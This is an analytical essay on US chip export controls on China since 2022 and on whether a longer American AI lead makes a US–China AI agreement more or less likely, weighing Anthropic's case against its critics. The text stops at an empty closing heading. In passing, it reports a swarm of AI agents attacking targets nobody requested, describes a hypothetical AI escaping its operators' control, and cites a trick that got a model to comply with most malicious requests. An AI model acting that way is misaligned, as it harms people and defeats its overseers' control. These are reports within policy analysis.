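# Chip export controls on China and its willingness to bargain over AI

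## What the chip controls restrict and what the two sides could bargain over

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them, partly to prolong its lead over China in AI. The two governments may one day want an agreement on AI development, such as shared safety tests or a limit on the riskiest training. Analysts disagree about how a longer American lead would affect China's willingness to sign. China might accept terms the United States wants because it has fallen behind and expects to fall further. It might also refuse, wait until its own chip industry has caught up, or retaliate.

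### How a chip control works

AI models learn by repeatedly multiplying very large tables of numbers. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) describe how the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for computer graphics, became the standard tool for this work because it does many multiplications at once. They cite estimates that large models' demand for computing doubles every 6 to 10 months. Compute, the computing capacity available to train and run AI systems, is therefore a scarce input, and unlike ideas or data it consists of physical objects that pass through customs.

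Few companies supply the hardware for advanced AI. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the GPUs in AI data centres. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and Korean and American firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. The factories depend on machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Chinese firms, led by Huawei, design their own AI chips but make far fewer.

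Chip export controls usually require the seller to apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, and rarely ban a sale outright. The standard BIS uses to review applications therefore matters as much as the list of controlled goods. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which introduced the first AI chip controls, set a "presumption of denial" for most applications, meaning BIS would refuse them unless the applicant could show why it should approve them. The same rule required licences for certain chipmaking machines and for Americans who help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

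To decide which chips to restrict, BIS scores them by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its restricted chips and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s for models that drew worldwide attention.

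The controls also cover goods made in other countries if those goods are the "direct product" of American technology, software or plant, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). For example, a Taiwanese factory that makes a powerful enough chip with American machines needs American permission to send it to a data centre in China.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

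On 17 October 2023 the Bureau issued two rules, one that blocked sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips to China and another, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), that covered chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then turned to the H20, a far weaker chip that stayed within the new limits. In December 2024 the Bureau extended the controls to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

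US policy then became less steady. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, then in July it reversed itself and promised to grant the licences. On 8 December, according to the legal news site JD Supra, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's much stronger H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government.

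The Bureau put that decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips up to about the level of the H200, case-by-case review replaced the presumption of denial. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test each shipment, and the exporter has to certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best product had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip it could export before the H200 decision, and 3.54 times afterwards. This single-chip ratio is a poor measure of how far ahead American AI is, which also depends on how many chips each side has and how well it uses them.

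Companies in China that could not buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres grew up in the region to serve them. The Bureau had once advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but it changed course in November 2026. Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the limit counts linked data centres together, that centres already above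 it have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that shipments to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand) now generally need one too.

Twelve million TPP is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is fewer than DeepSeek reportedly used, so the limit allows modest work but leaves little room for training a leading model at one site. Somewhat oddly, under the two 2026 rules a company in Shanghai may be approved for H200s at home, case by case, but the presumption of denial still applies if it wants the same chips for a subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia.

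### What officials say the controls are for

In the 2022 rule, the Bureau wrote that China was using advanced chips for nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military planning and the tracking of its own citizens, and that it meant to limit those uses. By that account, the controls deny specific capabilities to China's military, and the size of the overall US lead would not matter.

Three weeks before the rule came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a broader reason for such controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he dropped the "sliding scale" policy, under which the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also pointed to the restrictions on Russia after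 its invasion of Ukraine as proof that export controls could harm an adversary as well as keep goods out of its hands.

Later statements mostly follow Sullivan. The National Law Review's *BIS Unveils New Semiconductor Rules Against China* (2024) lists two objectives for the December 2024 package, which are to slow China's development of advanced AI and to hold back a home-grown Chinese chip industry. MeriTalk reported that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, spoke of impairing China's ability to "indigenize" production. Indigenisation, the replacement of foreign chips and machines with home-made ones, is the main way China could escape the controls. When the remote-access rule appeared, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would "help protect America's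 lead in the AI race."

The H200 decision fits less well. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau, defended it by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which treats Chinese customers as a source of American strength. None of these statements describes the controls as a way to bring China to an agreement. Sullivan later described the Biden policy, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, as competing "like hell" while managing the competition through intensive diplomacy, but the purpose of that diplomacy was to keep the race from turning into a conflict. Others have added the argument that a lead would get the United States better terms.

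### What a settlement could contain

A settlement here means an agreement between the two countries on how they develop, check or share advanced AI. How much the country that is behind would have to give up varies greatly with the terms.

An incident hotline would require almost nothing of either government beyond a promise to answer if, say, an AI system escaped its operators' control and attacked computers in the other country. Both sides would get a warning, and neither's position in the AI race would change. Common testing standards would require more, because the two countries would have to check new models for the same dangers before release, such as help with building biological weapons. Testing takes time and reveals some secrets, and the burden on each side depends on who writes the tests. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download, while their American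 competitors mostly keep theirs private, so a standard that stopped developers from publishing risky models this way could hurt the Chinese companies more.

Verified limits on training are a much bigger step. The usual proposal is to cap the compute a developer may use in one training run and check compliance through inspections or chip counts. Inspection has a particular drawback for a country under export controls, because it reveals how many chips the country has, where they came from and how good its domestic ones are. The level of the cap matters even more. A single cap near the leader's current level restrains the leader and lets the other side catch up, while caps proportional to the compute each side has today preserve the gap.

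A mutual slowdown raises the same problem more sharply. If both sides work at half speed, the side that is ahead stays ahead. If the leading side stops until the other catches up, it gives up its advantage. If the chip controls stay in force during the slowdown, the weaker side knows it will restart from behind if the deal collapses.

China could sign a hotline agreement whether the US lead in AI was large or small, so its signature would be weak evidence about the effect of the controls. The size of the lead, and how each side expects it to change, should decide whether China accepts verified limits or slowdowns.

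### Why opponents fail to agree

Economists and political scientists use bargaining theory to explain why opponents sometimes fight over things they could have divided. For example, Ana and Ben own neighbouring cafés, and both claim the courtyard between them, which is worth $100,000 to either. If they go to court, each has an even chance of winning and pays a lawyer $10,000, so the lawsuit is worth $40,000 to each of them. Both would therefore prefer any private split that gives each of them more than $40,000. The set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting is called the bargaining range. It exists here because settling saves Ana and Ben $20,000 in legal fees, which they can share.

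Now suppose that Ana will come into money next year and be able to hire lawyers who win nine times in ten. Today she offers Ben an even split on a handshake. But she could reopen the matter next year, when going to court will be worth nothing to Ben (a one-in-ten chance of $100,000, less the fee). Even if she is sincere now, she will have good reason to go back on the deal then. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself not to. Ben may do better to sue this week, while the odds are even and the judgment would be final. He has a preventive incentive, which is a reason to act against an opponent now because he expects his own position to be worse later. Ana has an incentive to prolong the talks until next year.

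Ana and Ben could solve their problem with a contract that a court would enforce. No court can enforce a contract between the United States and China, so they have to make do with substitutes such as inspections, or concessions that one side makes in advance and cannot take back.

In AI, the leader is the side with the greater capability, at present the United States, and the rival is the side behind, China. Ana stands for whichever side is gaining, whether or not it is the leader. If the controls widen the gap year after year, the United States is gaining, and China has to worry that an even stronger United States will not honour terms signed today. If China expects indigenisation to close the gap soon, then China is gaining. It would rather wait, and the United States has reason to doubt China's promises and press its advantage while it lasts. Much of the disagreement about the controls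 is about China's catch-up time, how long it expects to need to close the gap.

Three outcomes are possible: agreement, delay and conflict. In agreement, the two sides settle on terms and keep to them. In delay, they neither reach a deal nor deliberately harm each other. They may hold many meetings, but at least one side thinks it will get better terms later. Conflict means deliberately harming the other side, from cutting off minerals its chipmakers need to sabotaging data centres or, at the extreme, going to war over Taiwan and its chip factories. Different outcomes can occur on different issues at the same time. If the two governments sign a hotline agreement but keep racing on AI, for example, they have agreement on the hotline and delay on everything else.

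## The case that controls buy time for a better settlement

Some of the people who most want strict chip controls also want an agreement with China, and they think the controls make a good one more likely. The best known is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He and his company give four reasons, often without separating them. A China that expects to stay behind will accept terms it would refuse if it were nearly level. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down to make its AI safe without losing first place. Two countries in a close race will both skimp on safety. The country with the best AI writes the rules that other countries later adopt.

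Only the claim about a China that expects to stay behind is directly about bargaining; the others could be true even if China never signed an agreement.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

The fullest statement of the case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. Anthropic estimates there that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It thinks Chinese companies have stayed that close by smuggling chips, by renting them in foreign data centres, and by "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the United States and its allies shut off these routes, Anthropic writes, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". (The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since narrowed the route through foreign data centres.)

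Anthropic then describes two versions of 2028. In the one it hopes for, Washington has tightened the controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is still growing. When an American company releases a breakthrough model that year, China has nothing like it until 2029 or 2030. Other countries buy American AI and join the American side, and the United States has "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

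In the worse scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China adopts AI in its economy and military faster than the United States does. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across the developing world, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI.

The two scenarios leave out the cases that would test the claim about bargaining. Anthropic does not describe a 2028 in which the United States is two years ahead and China still refuses to negotiate, or one in which the two countries are level and sign a safety agreement because neither expects to win. The scenarios pair a large lead with cooperation and a small one with trouble, so they cannot show that the lead causes the cooperation. Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic says directly that the prospects for engagement are "best when the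 US maintains a large capabilities advantage", but it gives the point only a few sentences.

Anthropic also has money at stake. Chinese companies sell capable models at a fraction of the American price and threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Limits on those companies' chips, and on distillation, would protect Anthropic's sales. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June 2026, a few weeks after the paper came out, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But its China policy also loses it customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, said the company had stopped serving firms majority-owned by Chinese entities anywhere in the world. The commercial interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's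 estimate of the lead against other people's, but it has less bearing on whether the reasoning about bargaining is sound.

### Terms that China would otherwise refuse

Anthropic calls a lead "a fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. The courtyard dispute shows why that might be so. Once Ana could hire better lawyers, Ben would have taken almost any offer. If China's prospects without an agreement get worse, it should likewise be willing to settle for less.

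For this to work, China has to believe that it will stay behind for as long as it matters, which need not be forever. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei said that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. He thought the critical period for AI would be between 2026 and 2030, so controls that held for five years would be enough.

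Anthropic's evidence about what China expects is mixed. It reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies worry about falling further behind for lack of chips, but that Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile. Anthropic suspects the officials and state media of saying so to influence Washington. That may well be right, but officials would sign any settlement, and Anthropic's evidence of pessimism comes from executives. Beijing's actions also suggest that it hasn't given up on catching up. If it had, it would probably buy Nvidia's H200, which the United States is willing to sell. NDTV reports that Beijing has instead avoided the chip in order to develop its own chip industry.

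Amodei himself did not rely much on leverage in 2025. He told ChinaTalk that he was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation with China, though he thought the United States should try, and that treaties might make things 10% safer. He said compelling evidence that AI threatened every country, including China, could change the situation. On that view, China would negotiate because it feared the technology, and it might do so whether it was two months or two years behind.

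### Room to slow down

In that interview, Amodei instead argued that a lead would give the United States time to make sure its own AI systems are safe. If it were two years ahead, it might spend six months on safety and still be 18 months ahead. A country can also build a lead by developing AI faster, but that leaves it less time to be careful. Amodei therefore prefers to get some of the lead from controls, which hold the other side back. He said that if the two countries were level, the United States would have to worry both about unsafe Chinese systems and about China dominating it.

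By September 2026, Amodei wanted the slowdown to start. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each leading AI company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

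The essay's rule about China limits how far the first two steps can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, summarises the rule as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on safety. A lead of several months, Anthropic's estimate in May, is too short for that. A lead of 12 to 24 months could be enough, but the United States would have to use almost all of it. Controls might restore the lead as it was used up, but Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months already assumes tighter controls. So the slowdown Amodei wants probably needs China to slow down too, and the lead would at best let it start before China has agreed.

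Slowing down also reduces leverage. If the United States is two years ahead of China and uses 18 months of that lead for safety work, it will be only six months ahead, which is roughly the position from which Anthropic expects poor results. It can't use its full lead for both safety work and better terms. It could negotiate first and slow down afterwards, but that would delay the safety work, which Amodei thinks is urgent.

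America's lead could help bring about a settlement if its researchers used the extra time to study how AI systems go wrong. They might produce the compelling evidence of danger that Amodei said in 2025 could change China's mind, and China's fear of falling behind would then matter less.

### Less pressure to cut corners

Suppose an American company finds that its new model can help someone build a biological weapon, and that fixing the problem will take three months. If a Chinese company will release an equally capable model next month, the American company loses customers by waiting, and the public faces the same danger anyway. If the Chinese model is two years away, the American company loses little by waiting. Anthropic expects governments to face the same pressure, which could make them hesitate to regulate AI for fear of falling behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of American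 AI safety laws had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct".

As evidence of the danger, Anthropic cites Chinese companies' safety record. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, used a common trick to get around models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

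These figures are about companies that are already behind. Those companies might be cutting corners to catch up, in which case a wider gap could make Chinese companies more careless. Or Chinese companies might just care less about this kind of testing. Either way, the figures are poor evidence that a close race makes the leader careless, which the argument for a longer lead depends on.

The current US lead has not stopped American politicians from using China as a reason to hurry. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for his administration to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Perhaps a lead of several months is too short to ease the pressure, but neither Amodei nor Anthropic says how large a lead would be enough. A president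 who wanted to hurry could cite China's progress with almost any lead.

American companies also race one another. Amodei answers that a single law can bind all of them, whereas nothing comparable binds the United States and China. That seems right, but it means that a lead over China only makes such a law easier to pass, and Congress would still have to pass it.

### Rules that others join

Anthropic expects the political system that produces the best AI to shape the rules for everyone else. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes how this could happen through a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also test AI models against compatible standards, defend each other, and share benefits such as quicker approval of drugs that AI helped to discover. Membership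 would become increasingly attractive, and the coalition could admit less like-minded countries as they accepted its standards. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," he writes.

Support for a coalition of this kind extends beyond the AI companies. Chung, a former US intelligence officer who now studies technology competition at Princeton, proposes one in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*. He wants the United States and its allies to revive something like CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated limits on technology for the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. His plan, "compete, counter, cooperate", calls for cooperation with allies, other friendly countries and industry, but does not propose an agreement with China.

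A coalition like this has the most to offer countries that must buy their AI. China makes and sells its own AI, so it can compete for the same members. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and that Washington rushed to make a counteroffer. KPBS reports that Xi Jinping has called for a global AI governance framework among developing countries. Anthropic accepts that a country with weaker models could still win much of the world market on price. The world could therefore end up with two sets of AI rules even if the United States has a large lead in capability.

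Joining Amodei's coalition would also require much more of China than of, say, Brazil, because members have to reject AI-powered repression. Anthropic writes that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, so China would have to give up tools the party uses to stay in power. China might agree to test whether its models help people make biological weapons, which would not require giving up anything of that kind. A wide gap might make China willing to concede more for an agreement, but Amodei does not explain why it would concede that much.

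### What the United States would offer, and when

Coalition membership is the closest thing to an offer in either essay or in the May paper. In *2028*, Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but it does not say what the United States would concede, when it would do so, or how big a lead would be enough.

In September Amodei said he hoped Trump and Xi would agree at their summit that month to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to press coverage quoted in A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post. He described a "speed limit" on AI progress as a longer-term goal, and a very difficult one because of the military incentives. China could sign the weapons ban, or an agreement on an incident hotline, whatever the size of the US lead, but the speed limit is the kind of agreement that a lead is supposed to make possible.

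China might accept one version of the speed limit because it is behind. Suppose China is 12 months behind and expects to be 24 months behind in two years. An agreement that kept the gap at 12 months would be better for China than no agreement, and it would lower the risk of an AI disaster for both countries. If China instead expected to catch up in two years, it would give up a great deal by agreeing. The offer is therefore attractive only if China shares Anthropic's forecast that the gap will widen.

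The offer's value to China also depends on what happens to the controls after the deal. KPBS quotes Amodei's September essay: "global pacing will require cooperation with China". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on remote access to data centres. NDTV adds that he wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". If the controls kept tightening after the speed limit took effect, China would have agreed to slow down while its supply of compute fell further behind.

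In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Salib (2026) thinks that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He still argues that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Such a threat only works if the United States would hold back once China agreed, so the United States also has to promise to do so.

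Chung would not make that promise. He warns against using the controls as "simple bargaining chips" in a trade deal. His example is the Trump administration's agreement to suspend for one year a rule that extended its export blacklist to affiliates of the listed companies, in return for China suspending its controls on rare earths. He thinks such deals make allies less willing to cooperate and encourage companies to keep their Chinese business in the hope of looser rules. So people who want the United States to have a long lead disagree about whether it should ever give up any of that lead.

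Even a government that meant to bargain would be tempted to put it off. If the gap is growing, next year's terms should be better than this year's, and the same will be true next year. Anthropic describes the competition as "an ongoing contest for advantage" with no finish line. In the June essay, Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. A president who believed that would find the lead hardest to give up when it was largest, which is also when it should win the best terms. People who hold this position need a rule for when to stop waiting, such as a fixed date or inspections that China would have to accept, but they have not supplied one.

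One precedent in the September essay fits the argument badly. In a letter to a newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci notes that Amodei mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union signed in 1972, after it had roughly caught up with the United States. This is only one case, and nuclear missiles are far easier to count than AI capabilities.

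Time only helps if someone uses it to prepare an agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. Chung proposes that American companies rent computing power to China through cloud services instead of selling it chips. He intends this as a way to serve Chinese customers safely, but it could also help the United States make an offer. The United States could provide rented compute in return for inspections and cut it off if China cheated, which it cannot do with chips it has already sold.

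## The case that controls make China less willing to settle

An offer of rented computing power would help only if China trusted the country making it. Critics of the controls think a longer American lead would make that trust harder to build and a settlement less likely, for three reasons. China cannot tell from the controls whether the United States wants safety or domination, so it has to prepare for domination. It may accept being behind but refuse to sign an agreement that keeps it there. If it sees the United States widening the gap, it has a reason to act before its position gets worse.

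Answering one of the arguments about intention, status and prevention may not answer the others. An American president could convince Beijing that his motives were good and still offer a treaty that no Chinese leader would want to sign.

### One policy, two possible motives

Chinese officials cannot tell from chip controls alone whether the United States wants a lead in AI to give its researchers time to make the technology safe, and plans to share the benefits later, or wants the lead so that it can dictate terms to China. A government with either aim would deny China advanced chips, tighten the rules when smugglers found a way round them, and say it was doing so for safety.

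Chip export controls can make China less willing to sign a treaty limiting AI training without making its officials more suspicious of the United States. Suppose the officials think there is a 20% chance that the US government is hostile and insincere about the treaty. A sincere government would impose the controls too, so the controls give them no reason to change that estimate. But by lengthening the American lead in AI, the controls increase the harm to China if it signs and the United States is insincere. Say the treaty is worth 10 to China, in arbitrary units, if the United States is sincere. If the United States is insincere but its lead is short, China loses 20 by signing, because it has held back its own AI while a hostile government kept developing its own. On average the treaty is then worth 4 to China (80% of 10, minus 20% of 20), and China should sign. If the lead is long, the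 hostile government could do far more damage, say 100. The treaty is then worth minus 12 on average, and China should refuse.

On this argument, the length of the American lead in AI makes China less willing to settle. China would worry just as much about an equally long lead that American companies had built by working faster, without controls.

China can learn something about American aims from how American officials explain the controls. A government that only wanted to keep chips away from weapons laboratories would not need the "as large of a lead as possible" that Sullivan called for in 2022. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the early supporters of limits on compute worried about anyone misusing AI, including terrorists, and only later settled on China as the target. He adds that the companies making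 China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection to its military. This last point is weak, because an army can download a model that a civilian company has published. But Chinese officials who share Triolo's view will conclude that the United States wants to hold back more than their army.

There is some evidence the other way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing H200 sales, which suggests it is not consistently racing. A government set on domination would hardly sell its rival a much stronger chip, though one that wanted the 25% fee on those sales might. The Trump administration also changed its mind about the weaker H20 within a few months, so Beijing can't assume any of these decisions will last.

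Rendall and colleagues worry more about a security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe and respond, leaving both worse off. They doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its leaders do not talk publicly about such a race, and neither country has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. But they think China may feel compelled to start racing if American talk of a race takes hold. If it did, it would presumably be less interested in limits on training.

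To escape the dilemma, the first imaginary government has to do something that the second would not. It could share research on AI safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research seems easy and sensible, but it doesn't distinguish the two governments very well, because neither wants China to lose control of a powerful AI system.

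Letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres would better help China tell military from civilian uses of AI, but it would also expose far more secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the two uses often work in the same way, so inspectors who could rule out military ones would also see a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading countries and companies agree on standards, such as separate hardware, that would make military AI recognisable from outside.

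China has continued to take part in AI safety cooperation that demands little of it, which suggests that mistrust is less damaging than Triolo fears. Triolo writes that American policy has blocked progress on an international safety regime, but he also describes China presenting its own network of AI safety organisations at the Paris summit in February 2025, more than two years after the first controls. Chinese safety researchers joined a meeting on research priorities in Singapore that year, though no leading Chinese AI company attended. American blacklists make it harder for Chinese organisations to attend conferences. The controls may therefore have made such cooperation more awkward, but they did not end it, and nobody has yet tested whether China would accept cooperation that demands more.

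### Signing for second place

China is already behind in AI, but its leaders can call the gap temporary, blame it on American hostility and point to Huawei's progress. These explanations would no longer be convincing if China signed a treaty limiting it to, say, a fifth of America's compute.

Part of this objection is practical, because a treaty that fixed the ratio of American to Chinese compute would take away China's chance of catching up. But concern for status could lead China to refuse even a treaty that narrowed the gap. Suppose that without a treaty the United States would have ten times China's compute in three years, that a treaty would hold the ratio at five to one, and that Beijing believes both forecasts. A government that cared only about power and safety would sign. A government that cared about its standing might still refuse, because signing would mean agreeing to be behind,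 while the larger gap would have been imposed on it by the Americans.

Several writers come close to this argument. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, criticises proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence. They write that the proposals assume rivals "will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance", and they think China would move to prevent one. In The Cairo Review, Triolo objects to a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies could isolate its worst adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Triolo thinks that people who expect Beijing to do this are in for "a rude awakening".

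Neither passage separates pride from fear, though. If China refused Amodei's bargain, it might be protecting its standing, or it might not trust the coalition. These motives are hard to tell apart because no American government has offered China a deal that would clearly have helped its security but hurt its standing.

Countries do sometimes sign treaties that give them a lower status than others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons, yet nearly every country has joined it. In return, the others got help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. But China is one of the five, and its leaders may find it harder to accept a lower rank in AI than Sweden's leaders, for example, did in nuclear weapons.

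If status matters, China should find a single cap on training, which treats the two countries as equals, easier to accept than proportional caps, which write the American lead into the agreement. But people who want to preserve that lead need proportional caps. They could instead offer a single cap and keep the chip controls, but Beijing would presumably notice that it had the right to train a model it lacked the chips to train.

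### Acting before the gap grows

In the courtyard dispute, Ben had a reason to sue this week because Ana was about to hire better lawyers. According to the prevention argument, China is in a similar position. If the United States visibly tries to freeze or widen the gap, and China expects this to work, anything China can do to stop it will probably work better now than later.

Anthropic's argument about leverage also depends on China expecting to fall further behind. But China could respond to that expectation by retaliating instead of accepting worse terms, and if American officials encourage it, they cannot choose which response they get. China's response depends partly on whether it thinks an agreement would protect it once the United States was stronger, and partly on what retaliation would achieve.

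China has already retaliated in limited ways. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, describe China's 2025 restrictions on exports of rare earth metals and magnets as unprecedented and as a sign that it is more willing to escalate. They add that this economic leverage may diminish over time, which gives China a reason to use it early. But China can retaliate and still make a deal. It later suspended these controls as its side of the trade deal that Chung criticised, so in that case the pressure led to a bargain, though a small one.

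### The Taiwan window

Powers-Riggs, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Bresnick, of Georgetown University, worry mainly about something much worse than a minerals embargo. They point out that nearly all of the most powerful AI chips come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so the American lead in AI depends on an island that China claims as its own.

For years many people thought that Taiwan's chip factories helped to protect it, because China needed the chips too and a war would have cut off its own supply. The export controls have weakened this "silicon shield" by denying China the best chips. If the factories stopped, the United States would lose most of its supply of new AI chips, while China would lose much less because it has already had to manage without them. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect an invasion to damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI. They note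 that China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the United States committed in its one-off CHIPS Act.

If Chinese leaders came to believe that American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough that China couldn't match in time, they could slow the Americans down by taking Taiwan or cutting it off. Doing so would also serve a goal the Communist Party has had for decades.

An attack on Taiwan would do less harm to American AI once the United States relied less on Taiwan for chips. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in 2025 and has committed more than $100 billion to expanding there. The Arizona chips still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not expect the United States to achieve meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. If China ever meant to attack to harm American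 AI, it would want to do so before the United States reached that point.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point to political dates in the same period. Xi Jinping has told the army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the Party Congress late that year may be his last as leader, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

They write that Taiwan is "fundamentally a political issue for China" and that political considerations will weigh most with Beijing, and they do not claim that AI would decide the matter. They also list reasons for Xi to hold back, including a fragile economy and doubts about the army's readiness after its corruption scandals. He may also think that American talk of AGI is hype. So on their account the AI race gives China an extra reason to act against Taiwan, but China might act or hold back for other reasons.

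The extra reason to invade, slowing American AI, is strongest if a breakthrough is a few years off. If it were a year away, American companies might well reach it with the chips already in their data centres, which would keep running after an invasion. If it were 15 years away, American factories would have replaced much of Taiwan's output and China might have caught up by itself. To attack for this reason, Chinese leaders would have to be fairly sure of the timing, though nobody else is.

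The argument also depends on which controls are in force. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick were writing before the United States agreed to sell China the H200, another chip that TSMC makes. Every H200 that a Chinese company relied on would give China a little more to lose from a war, but Beijing has mostly avoided buying them. The remote-access rule gives China less to lose, because Chinese companies that rented chips made in Taiwan through data centers in Malaysia also had a stake in the factories there. So the rule may strengthen the controls but weaken what is left of the shield.

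### Sabotage as a brake on both sides

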